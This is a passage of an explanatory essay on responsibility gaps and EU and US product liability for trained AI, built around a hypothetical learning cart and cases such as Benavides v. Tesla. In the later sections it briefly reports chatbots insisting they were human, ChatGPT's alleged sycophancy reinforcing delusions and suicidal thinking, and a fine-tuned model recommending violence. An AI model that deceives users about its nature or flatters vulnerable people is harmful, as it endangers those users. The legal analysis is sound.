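Matthias also briefly considers whether a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without proper warnings. He allows that it might, but calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. The cart does have an alternative, the one-line formula. An engineer who chose the network anyway needs a reason, such as better performance with heavy loads, and the safety inspector can ask whether that reason justified the risk.

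The reply is weaker when engineers have no workable alternative, as with recognising pedestrians on camera. The choice of method may then be justified, so identifying who made it doesn't give us anyone to blame. Luck is also a problem. Suppose two managers release the same network on the same evidence, and only one manager's cart injures somebody. If they are to blame only for the choice, they deserve equal blame, though most people would be much angrier with the manager whose cart caused the injury.

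### Assigning or accepting responsibility

Deborah Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that technology alone can't create a responsibility gap. While people develop a technology, they negotiate who will be responsible for it, so if nobody ends up responsible, that is because people allowed it. The FAA's decision to hold the designer and maintainer of an AI system accountable is one way of assigning that responsibility.

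Johnson's argument works well for accountability and liability, which people can assign by making rules, but less well for blame. A company can appoint a "responsible person" for the cart, but if that person had no way to discover the danger, blaming them is the kind of injustice Matthias wanted to avoid.

Perhaps someone can volunteer to take responsibility. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that a high-ranking officer accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (Maximilian Kiener, 2022) rejects this proposal and argues that people can and should take on the duty to answer for the harm after it happens.

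Accepting responsibility in advance gives the volunteer a strong reason to check the machine first. But someone can agree to take the blame without deserving it, and a company could pay a junior employee to agree. Accepting a duty to answer afterwards avoids an open-ended commitment, but it depends on somebody being willing. The volunteer could also tell the injured technician little about the 65 weights beyond how the company trained and tested them.

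### Four gaps in one cart

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias identified only one of four gaps. To apply all four to the cart, suppose that it belongs to a public hospital and carries blood samples.

| Gap | What is missing | On the trained cart |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Each engineer has a legitimate excuse, because none of them could have predicted or prevented the injury alone |
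| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions and reasons to one another | The technician asks why the cart didn't stop, and the engineer can only describe the training and tests |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its actions to citizens | The hospital refers questions to its supplier, which keeps the training data secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to fulfil it | The engineer who writes the objective assumes that people near the rail are the safety team's concern |

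Training the controller affects some of these gaps more than others. A controller that used the one-line formula with K set to 3 could injure the same hand, and whether its engineers deserved blame would again depend on what they should have checked. Training affects moral accountability more. The engineer who used the formula can tell the technician that the cart ran 17 centimetres past the mark because the gain was too high for such a slow motor.

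The other two gaps come largely from secrecy and the division of work, so they can arise with any software. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite private contractors who were unable or unwilling to explain errors in the systems that some US states used for allocating welfare benefits. The gap in active responsibility is probably the easiest to close in the cart's case, because the company can close it before anyone gets hurt. It can tell one engineer to list everyone who might be near the rail, and require that list before anyone writes the objective.

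To address all four gaps, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing for *meaningful human control*, which means aligning the machine and the organisation around it with people's reasons and abilities. They only sketch the idea. For the cart, it would at least require that the controller respond to a hand on the rail and that whoever supervises the cart be able to stop it in time, but it wouldn't require anyone to understand the weights.

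### Many hands, and the nearest operator

Political theorists call it the *problem of many hands* when so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to blame any one of them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a crash involving an automated car. The driver, the carmaker, two software companies, other drivers whose data the system uses, a standards agency and a regulator could all have contributed to it.

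The cart has a smaller version of the problem. One engineer wrote the objective, a second built a simulator without people in it, a third ran the tests, and a manager approved the release. Each could reasonably have thought that someone else was addressing the risk to the technician's hands. The problem is older than machine learning. Boeing had it when its engineers discussed how a failed sensor would affect MCAS.

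Training makes it harder to separate people's contributions. The calibration history of a hand-tuned controller can show who approved each value, but in a trained network the objective and the simulator both affect all 65 weights. However, investigators can repeat the training, which they can't do with a design meeting. They could add hands to the simulator, penalise collisions, train a few dozen new networks from different random starting weights, and see how many stop in time. If nearly all do, the omission mattered.

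When many people contributed, blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that it often falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

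On the cart, this could happen to a technician whose job is to hold a stop button. At 60 centimetres per second, the cart covers 30 centimetres in half a second. A company that blames the technician for pressing too late assumes that the technician could have reacted in time, which it may never have tested. Boeing similarly assumed that pilots would respond to an unintended MCAS activation within four seconds. Operators can still be at fault, for example if the technician taped over the position sensor, but an investigator should first ask whether the operator had the time and information to prevent the accident.

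### What an engineer's signature means

Matthias considers having a human expert check every output and take responsibility for it, but rejects this for a machine that diagnoses lung cancer because it is meant for places where no expert is available. But a machine's design normally exists before the machine goes into use, so an expert has time to check it, and the engineering profession has long required such checks for some kinds of work.

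American states license professional engineers, who sign and seal documents such as plans for buildings and water systems. They may seal only work that was under their *responsible charge*. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement by the National Society of Professional Engineers, requires the engineer to be actively engaged "from conception to completion". The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally or supervise and control those who do. Reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them does not qualify as responsible charge.

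NSPE's ethics board applied this definition to AI in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An environmental engineer used unfamiliar AI tools to draft a report on a contaminant and plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

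The board decided that using AI to draft the plans was not unethical in itself, but that the engineer had sealed them without maintaining responsible charge. It compared the tool to an engineering intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints, then question and understand the work before accepting it. The engineer had checked the report carefully, but it still fell partly short because the engineer had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out technical citations. The board found no general duty to tell clients about the use of AI, although it favoured doing so when AI plays a substantial role.

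The board had reached similar conclusions about older technology. In 1990 it allowed engineers to seal documents made with computer-aided design software. In 1998 it considered a CD-ROM advertised as letting even someone who had never designed a highway do so by clicking on a window. It ruled that an engineer couldn't ethically use such a product to offer design services in a field where they had no experience.

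Other professional bodies take a similar position. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI as a tool and holds engineers responsible for whatever they seal. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) states that AI "cannot be held accountable". The national council of licensing boards adopted a statement in 2025 that requires independent checks of AI outputs. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent that statement to engineers in January 2026 but noted that it was not part of Idaho law (*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, 2026).

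Under PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), engineers in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador can't defend themselves in disciplinary proceedings by blaming the software. PEGNL, which regulates the province's engineers, leaves liability to the courts.

These bodies have closed one version of Matthias's responsibility gap by rule, much as Johnson's argument would suggest. An engineer who seals a design accepts responsibility in advance, but only after having the authority to change or reject it, which is fairer than holding the engineer responsible without that authority.

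### Can an engineer sign on test evidence alone?

Most of these rulings seem to have been written for drafting tools. When AI drafts a plan for a pipe, the result is an ordinary plan that an engineer can check with the same calculations they would use on a colleague's. With the cart's network, nobody can read the design itself.

An engineer who trained that network would meet part of NSPE's standard better than the engineer in the groundwater case, because they took part from the beginning, chose the objective and the simulator, and challenged the result with tests. But they can't claim to understand the result in the way the ethics board expects.

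The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) goes further in its AI guidelines, requiring that the engineer be able to reproduce the output "independently from any AI program". Running the training again might produce the same 65 weights, but it wouldn't be independent of an AI program. The engineer could write the one-line formula that does the same job, but would then have little need for the network. Read literally, the condition rules out sealing the network at all.

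PEGNL's requirements are less strict, and the cart's engineer could meet them without being able to explain any of the weights. Engineers who build their own model must be able to show where the data came from, how they checked the data and outputs, and how a qualified professional reviewed the results. The minimum checks include testing the model on problems with known answers, on changed inputs, and on unusual cases. If nobody can inspect a tool's internal logic, PEGNL accepts that full verification may be impractical and asks for closer oversight and independent review.

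Engineers already rely on tests for properties they can't calculate exactly. They crush samples of concrete, for example, to find out how strong a batch is. But they know why the rest of a well-mixed batch should resemble the samples, whereas they have no comparable reason to trust the network in untested cases.

To sign honestly, the engineer would therefore have to certify only what the evidence supports. If a network chosen before testing completed 300 independent runs without a failure, the engineer could certify with 95% confidence that the network fails less than 1% of the time under the tested conditions. That may be enough for a cart that carries empty boxes behind a fence, but not for one that works beside people's hands.

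To sign for the second cart, the engineer needs to understand some part of its design. They could use the version whose network only picks a limited gain, and add a guard that keeps hands off the rail. The stability argument and the drawing of the guard would then support signing for the cart's safety, and the tests would only have to show how well it performs. Tests alone are a reasonable basis for signing if a failure would do little harm, or if something the engineer can explain keeps the harm small.

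Often no licensed engineer has to sign off on a design, because most American states don't require a license for engineers who design products for a manufacturer. A company could therefore sell the cart without anyone in responsible charge. The National Society of Professional Engineers wants to change this for AI systems that directly affect public safety, and holds that the people who design, develop, deploy or oversee them should meet the same standards as licensed engineers.

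NSPE's *AI Advances* also recommends involving a licensed engineer or certified individual with the authority to reject an AI project's methods. NSPE represents licensed engineers, so it has an interest in the proposal. Still, before anyone trained a network to control the cart, such a person could reject that approach, which neither the tester nor the technician with the stop button can do.

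## Who is liable under European product law?

European product law has been based on *liability without fault* since 1985. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. The manufacturer is not liable for every injury, because a product can hurt someone without being defective, as a sharp kitchen knife can.

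The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces the 1985 rules for products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Member states must write it into their own laws. Its articles contain the rules, and its recitals explain them. Courts can use a recital to interpret an article but not to override it.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

Article 4 defines software as a product. Recital 13 includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or over the internet, but excludes information, such as an e-book or source code on its own. The cart's network is therefore covered as part of the cart, and would also be covered if another company sold it as a separate controller. In that case, the visitor could claim the full amount from either company. People who publish free software outside any business are exempt, but a cart maker that builds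 their software into its product is liable for defects in it.

A company can't avoid liability by arguing that nobody wrote the design. Under Article 4(10), a manufacturer is any person or company that develops a product, or that "has a product designed or manufactured". The drafters were probably thinking of firms that hire outside designers, but the words also cover a firm that sets an objective and leaves the design to an optimiser. Such a firm also develops the cart in the ordinary sense, since it chooses the objective and trains the network. The optimiser can't be the manufacturer, because it is neither a natural nor a legal person. The injured person therefore has a company to claim from, even if Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame. If that company is outside the EU, they can also claim from the importer.

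### What makes a trained product defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. This test is the same for every kind of defect, whereas American law often has a separate test for designs. The European test concerns how safe the cart is, so it applies in the same way whether the cart runs 17 centimetres past its mark because an engineer set K to 3 or because training produced bad weights.

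A warning sign on the rail wouldn't be enough to make a dangerous cart safe. The European Union explains in recital 31 that makers must allow for foreseeable lapses of concentration and for children's behaviour. A court may still reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

Article 7(2)(c) requires courts to consider any ability of the product to keep learning after its sale. Recital 32 states more directly that a manufacturer who designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This matters more for a cart that retrains itself every night than for the cart here, whose weights stay fixed after loading.

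### A sale, an update and a retraining

Suppose the following happens:

1. In March 2027, the maker sells the trained cart to a warehouse, where it carries boxes behind a fence.
2. In June 2027, the maker sends the cart new weights over the internet so that it can carry heavier loads.
3. In May 2028, the warehouse retrains the network to bring exhibits to visitors in a museum workshop, and sells the cart to the museum.
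4. In 2029, the cart breaks a visitor's finger.

Article 11(1)(c) lets a maker escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. This defence suits a kettle, which the maker can't change after the sale, better than the cart, which the maker kept changing. Article 11(2) therefore removes the defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, as long as that cause is within the *manufacturer's control*. If the June update introduced the fault, the maker can't escape liability by proving that the cart was safe when sold in March.

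The warehouse becomes liable as a manufacturer if its retraining was a *substantial modification*. Article 4(18) refers first to product safety law, which for a motorised cart probably means the EU's rules on machinery. If those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk. The retraining appears to meet both conditions, because the cart now works within reach of visitors' hands instead of behind a fence.

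The size of the change in the file doesn't matter. A customer who raises K from 0.3 to 3 changes only one number, but this creates a collision hazard and so meets the second condition. However, if the maker's manual permits any K below 6, the maker can hardly argue that it didn't foresee the change. A maker that declares a range of settings safe therefore keeps much of the liability for what customers do within that range.

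It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning an AI model counts as a substantial modification. The law firm Freshfields points out that the AI Act has no explicit concept of substantial modification for general-purpose models, so a court may have no threshold to take from it. The court could then apply the two conditions about purpose and hazard. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code might well meet them, although it uses far less computation than the European Commission's threshold for becoming the model's provider.

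The retraining also has to take place outside the maker's control. Under Article 4(5), the maker has control over changes that it makes, authorises or consents to, but it also has control if it is merely able to send updates. Read literally, the second part would cover the warehouse's retraining, because the maker could still have updated the cart in 2028. The warehouse would then not count as a manufacturer, and the maker would be liable for a change it knew nothing about.

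That can't be what the drafters wanted. Under recital 39, the question is whether the *modification* was outside the original maker's control, and under recital 18, making a change technically possible is not the same as consenting to it. On this narrower reading, the maker is responsible for the retraining only if it approved the change, for example by selling a retraining kit for use around the public. No court has yet had to choose between the two readings.

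If the narrower reading is right, the outcome depends on where the fault came from:

| Cause of the injury | The maker | The warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| The position sensor was faulty from the start | Liable | Not liable, if it proves that the defect is in a part the retraining didn't affect |
| The June update made the cart overshoot, and the retraining didn't correct this | Liable, even though the cart was safe when sold | Probably liable too, since the retraining affected the whole network |
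| The retrained network arrives too fast for a room with visitors | Not liable, if it proves that the defect probably arose later and that it didn't approve the retraining | Liable |

Investigators could tell the second case from the third by running all three sets of weights on the readings from the accident, so both companies have a reason to keep old weight files. If both are liable, the visitor can claim full compensation from either one, and that company can try to recover a share from the other. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the visitor.

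Claims normally expire ten years after a product reaches the market, so claims over the original cart end in March 2037. A substantial modification starts a new period, which would run until May 2038 for the retrained cart. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a later modification or update could also bring a cart sold before the changeover under the new law instead of the 1985 rules.

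### Proving a defect in 65 weights

A person injured by a network usually cannot explain why it failed. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), an analysis of the burden of proof, lists opacity, unpredictability and continued learning among the features that make it hard to prove a defect or its link to the damage. The new law addresses this in two stages.

First, a visitor who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose its evidence, which for the cart would include the objective, the training record, the test results and the weights. The court can require the company to present this evidence in an understandable form. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the cart was defective.

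Second, Article 10(4) helps if the visitor still faces "excessive difficulties" even with the disclosed evidence. The visitor then has to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the injury, and the court presumes the defect or the causal link accordingly. The European Union names machine learning in recital 48 as one source of difficulty and adds that the visitor doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

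The cart's maker could fairly object that its network isn't difficult to examine, since an expert can rerun it on the readings from the accident. But rerunning it also makes the defect easy to prove. The presumption matters more for a large network that processes camera images. A company that can't explain its own design will also find the presumption harder to rebut, so the missing design rationale hurts the company rather than the visitor.

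The threshold may differ between countries. According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of national laws by the law firm Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", although member states have no express permission to vary this rule. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at the same firm, expect claimants to look for the courts with the most favourable standard.

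### Does unpredictability excuse the maker?

Under the *development-risk defence* in Article 11(1)(e), a maker escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. Recital 52 refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the maker's own ignorance is no excuse. The recital also applies this standard for as long as the maker controls the product. A maker that can still update the cart in 2028 therefore has to keep up with testing methods published after the sale.

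*A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024) calls this defence critical for AI providers and describes it as covering defects that nobody could *foresee*. The directive's word is *discovered*, and the difference is large for trained networks. An engineer can't foresee from the 65 weights that the cart will overshoot with a 20-kilogram load, but can discover it by running the cart with that load. The defence should therefore fail for the cart, because the maker could have simulated a hand on the rail and the network is small enough to test millions of times.

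The difficult case arises when the maker of a large network knew that training can produce behaviour nobody can predict, tested the product thoroughly, and still missed a strange failure. A court would have to decide whether the requirement of discoverability applies to the particular failure, which nobody knew how to look for, or to the general danger, which everyone in the field knew about.

The maker has several arguments from the law's wording. Suspecting that a network has hidden faults is different from discovering one. If suspicion were enough to defeat the development-risk defence, no maker of a trained network could use it, yet the EU kept the defence without an exception for AI. The exceptions in Article 11(2) apply only to the defence that a defect arose later. Recital 32, on unexpected behaviour, explains when a product is defective, and a maker needs the development-risk defence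 only if the product is defective.

A decision under the 1985 directive, which had a nearly identical defence, offers some support for this. In *Scholten v Sanquin* (1999), a patient had caught HIV from a blood transfusion. An Amsterdam court found the blood defective but accepted the defence, because no test at the time could detect the virus so soon after the donor's infection.

An English court reached the opposite conclusion in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when doctors knew that some blood carried the virus but could not tell which bags. The judge held that a supplier who knows about a risk can't use the defence, even if it cannot find the risk in a particular bag. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken a similar view in 1995 about a reusable mineral water bottle that exploded because of a tiny crack. On this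 reasoning, a company that sells a product knowing that its method yields unpredictable behaviour has accepted the risk.

The maker can reply that these cases were about individual bad units, such as an infected bag or a cracked bottle, while every copy of a network has the same weights. But that difference also helps the injured person, because it means every copy is unpredictable, and the maker knew this when it chose the method, a choice the injured person had no part in.

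The defence looks weak if people in the field already knew the *kind* of failure, even if nobody could have predicted the trigger, as when a car's camera system misses a pedestrian in unusual clothing. The maker has a better argument if the kind of failure was itself new, as when researchers first found that training on insecure code could make a model recommend violence. Even then, the injured person could answer that asking the model a few ordinary questions would have revealed the problem. The Court of Justice of the European Union will probably have to settle how much searching "could be discovered" implies.

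The answer also depends on the country. According to Lanphear and colleagues, most national drafts keep the defence. Finland excludes it entirely, Hungary limits it for medicines that patients use as instructed, and Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering. According to the *PLD implementation tracker*, the Netherlands keeps it because its government sees no sign that excluding it would be desirable. Under Article 18, a state could still remove the defence for a specific category of products, perhaps machines that keep learning after sale. It would have to justify this on public interest grounds, notify the European Commission and normally wait up to six months.

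### Where the law stands in December 2026

The directive's original text applied to products marketed "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 rules continued only for products marketed before that date, so neither would have covered a cart first sold on 9 December itself. In May 2026, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the wording to "after 8 December".

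Member states have until 9 December to pass their own laws, and many have been slow. By about September 2026, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, press release, 2026). In Austria, public consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had still not sent a bill to parliament in early December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

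A state's delay in passing the new law matters to injured people because a directive can't by itself impose duties on a private company. Until the law is passed, the state's courts have to apply the old one and interpret it as closely to the directive as its wording allows. An injured visitor might therefore have to prove the defect without the directive's new presumptions.

The European Commission also proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Fault still matters in cases the product rules don't cover. The museum, for example, isn't a manufacturer, so a visitor who blames it for letting people stand too close to the rail has to rely on national fault law. Privacy violations, discrimination and purely financial losses also don't by themselves give anyone a claim under the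 product rules.

Those rules also don't cover a system that its developer is still testing and has neither sold nor put into service. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), this gap has become more important since AI agents began causing harm during tests. The European Parliament debated the question in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, which the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

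## Who is liable under American product law?

American product liability is mostly state law, so the cart's maker could win in one state and lose in another on the same facts. Courts generally recognise three kinds of defect, as does the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts can choose whether to follow the Restatement.

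| Kind of defect | What is wrong | On the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | One unit differs from the design the maker intended | One cart leaves the factory with a corrupted weight file |
| Design | Every unit is dangerous because of its design | Every cart runs past its mark with a heavy load |
| Warning | The maker leaves out a danger that users need to know about | The manual doesn't mention the overshoot |

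A maker is liable for a manufacturing defect even if it took all possible care. A design defect is harder to prove. Every unit matches the design, so the claimant has to show that the design itself was wrong.

Training can make it hard to tell a manufacturing defect from a design defect. Suppose the factory trains a separate network for each cart, and one in a thousand turns out badly. A technician injured by that cart could claim it was badly made. The maker could reply that its training method occasionally produces such a network, which would make the dispute about design.

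### Two tests for a design

Under section 2(b) of the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". Lawyers call this the *risk-utility test*.

The older *consumer-expectations test* doesn't require an alternative design. A product fails it if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in any other way the maker could foresee. Florida claimants can rely on either test or both, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The consumer-expectations test is closer to the European one and suits the technician's case well, since people who work beside a cart expect it not to hit a hand 10 centimetres beyond its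 mark. It works less well for products that ordinary people have no clear expectations about.

To illustrate the risk-utility test, suppose a company sells 100,000 carts without a bumper that cuts the motor on contact, and the bumper would have cost 40 dollars per cart. Over their working lives, the carts are expected to injure 12 people without the bumper and 4 with it, and each injury costs a million dollars.

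| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the bumpers | 100,000 × $40 | $4 million |
| Harm avoided | (12 − 4) × $1 million | $8 million |

The bumper costs 40 dollars and prevents 80 dollars' worth of harm, so a court could well find the cart defective without it. The four remaining injuries wouldn't by themselves make the improved cart defective, because the law doesn't require a product that can never hurt anyone. Real juries also weigh things that are hard to price, such as how useful the product is.

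### What is the design of a trained cart?

A claimant who proposes an alternative design needs to know which design it would replace. For the cart with the trained network, at least five things could count as that design.

| If the design is | The alternative could be | The claimant has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The 65 weights | Other weights | That they are safer, and that the maker could have found them |
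| The training data or simulator | A simulator with hands on the rail | That training in it would have produced a network that stops |
| The training method | A penalty for collisions in the objective | That training with the penalty would have produced a network that stops |
| The guards around the network | A bumper that cuts the motor | That the bumper would have stopped the cart in time |
| The choice to train at all | The one-line formula | That the formula does the job well enough, and more safely |

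The first answer, that the design consists of the weights, is the worst for the claimant, because nobody can argue from the weights themselves that one of them should have been different. A May 2026 article in the National Law Review raises this problem for language models, whose developers may argue that design-defect analysis doesn't fit because nobody can trace a particular output to a particular piece of programming. That objection is serious if the weights are the design, but it has little force against a claim about a missing bumper.

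The last answer doesn't involve the weights either, but the maker can reply that the simpler machine is worse at its job. With the slow motor and K set to 0.3, the formula never overshoots, but it takes about 18 seconds to bring a cart from 30 centimetres away to within a centimetre of its mark. If the network does this in two seconds, a jury might not consider the formula a reasonable alternative.

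Claimants therefore have good reason to focus on the guards, because an expert can measure how far a cart rolls after its bumper cuts the motor, regardless of what the network was doing at the time.

### When the alternative is another training run

The calculation is much less certain if the claimant proposes retraining with hands in the simulator, even if that also costs 4 million dollars. Retraining changes all 65 weights, so the new network may stop for hands but overshoot with a load that the old one handled well. If retraining causes four new injuries on average, for example through a one-in-three chance of a fault that injures 12 people, the saving falls from 8 million dollars to 4 million and the alternative only breaks even.

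The claimant's expert can retrain the network a few dozen times to show that the maker could probably have avoided this injury, but showing that retraining would have reduced injuries overall is far harder. If 100,000 carts each make 200 trips a day for five years, they make 36.5 billion trips in total, so four injuries amount to one in about 9 billion trips. Demonstrating a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 27 billion injury-free trips, by the rule of three. A civil court requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, but even 50% confidence would take about 6 billion injury-free trips.

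If nobody can say what retraining would have done, that uncertainty tends to hurt the claimant in Florida and the maker in California. In Florida, the claimant has to prove the defect. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

Developers of large models have a better reason to claim uncertainty than the cart's maker does. Fine-tuning on insecure code unexpectedly made models recommend violence, so a developer can plausibly argue that the claimant's proposed change might have caused some other harm. But a developer may have trained and tested several versions of its model. Claimants can demand those test results before trial, and their case is much stronger if they can point to a safer version that already existed rather than a hypothetical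 one.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He had pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 miles per hour, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it did not sound a warning about them or brake.

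The claimants argued that the car was defective because it lacked three technologies, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists:

1. *Geofencing*, which would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road.
2. A camera to check that he was watching the road.
3. Automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

The first two are guards, and a jury can judge them without knowing how the software works. Tesla's manual said its automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers use it elsewhere. Cadillac already sold a system that worked only on the roads it was meant for, and federal crash investigators had recommended such limits in 2017. McGee's car had also suspended Autopilot 23 times in three months because he was inattentive. He often got it back by pulling over,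 shifting into park and driving on.

The braking claim was harder to prove. The claimants' expert, Mary Cummings, could not tell whether the emergency brakes had failed or Autopilot had suppressed them, because the systems depended on each other in ways she found opaque. The judge still let the case go to a jury, because the experts had also identified defects in Autopilot's cruise control, in how it monitored drivers, and in where it would operate.

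Tesla replied that its design matched industry standards in 2019 and that McGee was to blame. He admitted that he could have avoided the crash by watching the road, and the claimants' experts conceded that he might have crashed even without Autopilot. But an injury can have more than one legal cause, and a manufacturer must allow for carelessness it can foresee. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla owed about $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant.

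The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the appeal was still pending in August (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

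In its brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for adding one safety technology without adding others, and that this will discourage companies from adding any. It also points out that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may brake for hazards that don't exist, and the car behind may then hit it. That is a good argument against this technology, and the risk-utility test already takes such risks into account. The argument has less force against geofencing, which a competitor was already selling.

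### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first question about a chatbot is whether it is a product at all. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. She alleged that the chatbots imitated human hesitation and often insisted they were real people, and that the app was rated as suitable for 12-year-olds.

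The company argued that software can't be a product under this law because it isn't a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025 the judge let the product claims proceed only where they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to the order quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google also had to defend itself as a possible component maker, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*.

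A missing age check is easy to classify as part of the app rather than its expressions, because an age check is a safeguard outside the model. Behaviour that comes from training is much harder to classify. If a model has learned to insist that it is human, that tendency is part of how the app works, but users encounter it only as words.

The free-speech organisation FIRE argued that the judge had given too little weight to the developer's right to speak. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) describes training and fine-tuning as "indisputably expressive decisions by their developers to produce desired outputs". That argument could hurt the developer in a product case, because a developer that chose its model's outputs can't easily claim that nobody designed them. The developer could answer that it chose a general style without foreseeing any particular sentence.

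In January 2026, before a jury could hear the case, the parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the suit, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Nolan (*Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed in principle to settle several other families' suits.

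The ruling is therefore one trial judge's early-stage view and doesn't bind other courts. Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats it as part of a trend in which courts look at what software does and how its features work, first for social media and now for chatbots. The law professor Eric Goldman is more sceptical, warning in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give claimants false hope, or that successful lawsuits may eventually "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

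### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the other ChatGPT cases

California courts may have to decide how far product law applies to a model's training. The family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, is suing OpenAI in San Francisco. In January 2026 a judge grouped the case with others alleging that ChatGPT caused mental health problems or pushed users to suicide. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts 12.

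The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thinking and gave users information about how to harm themselves. According to the National Law Review, they blame its "sycophantic design" (its tendency to agree with users), missing safety features, and a rushed release without adequate testing.

Claims about missing safety features fit the approach that worked against Tesla. Claims about sycophancy are harder because they concern what the model learned, and the claimants may have to show that different training would have made it safer overall. Other versions of the same model could help them, since an expert with access can give two finished versions the same conversations and compare the answers.

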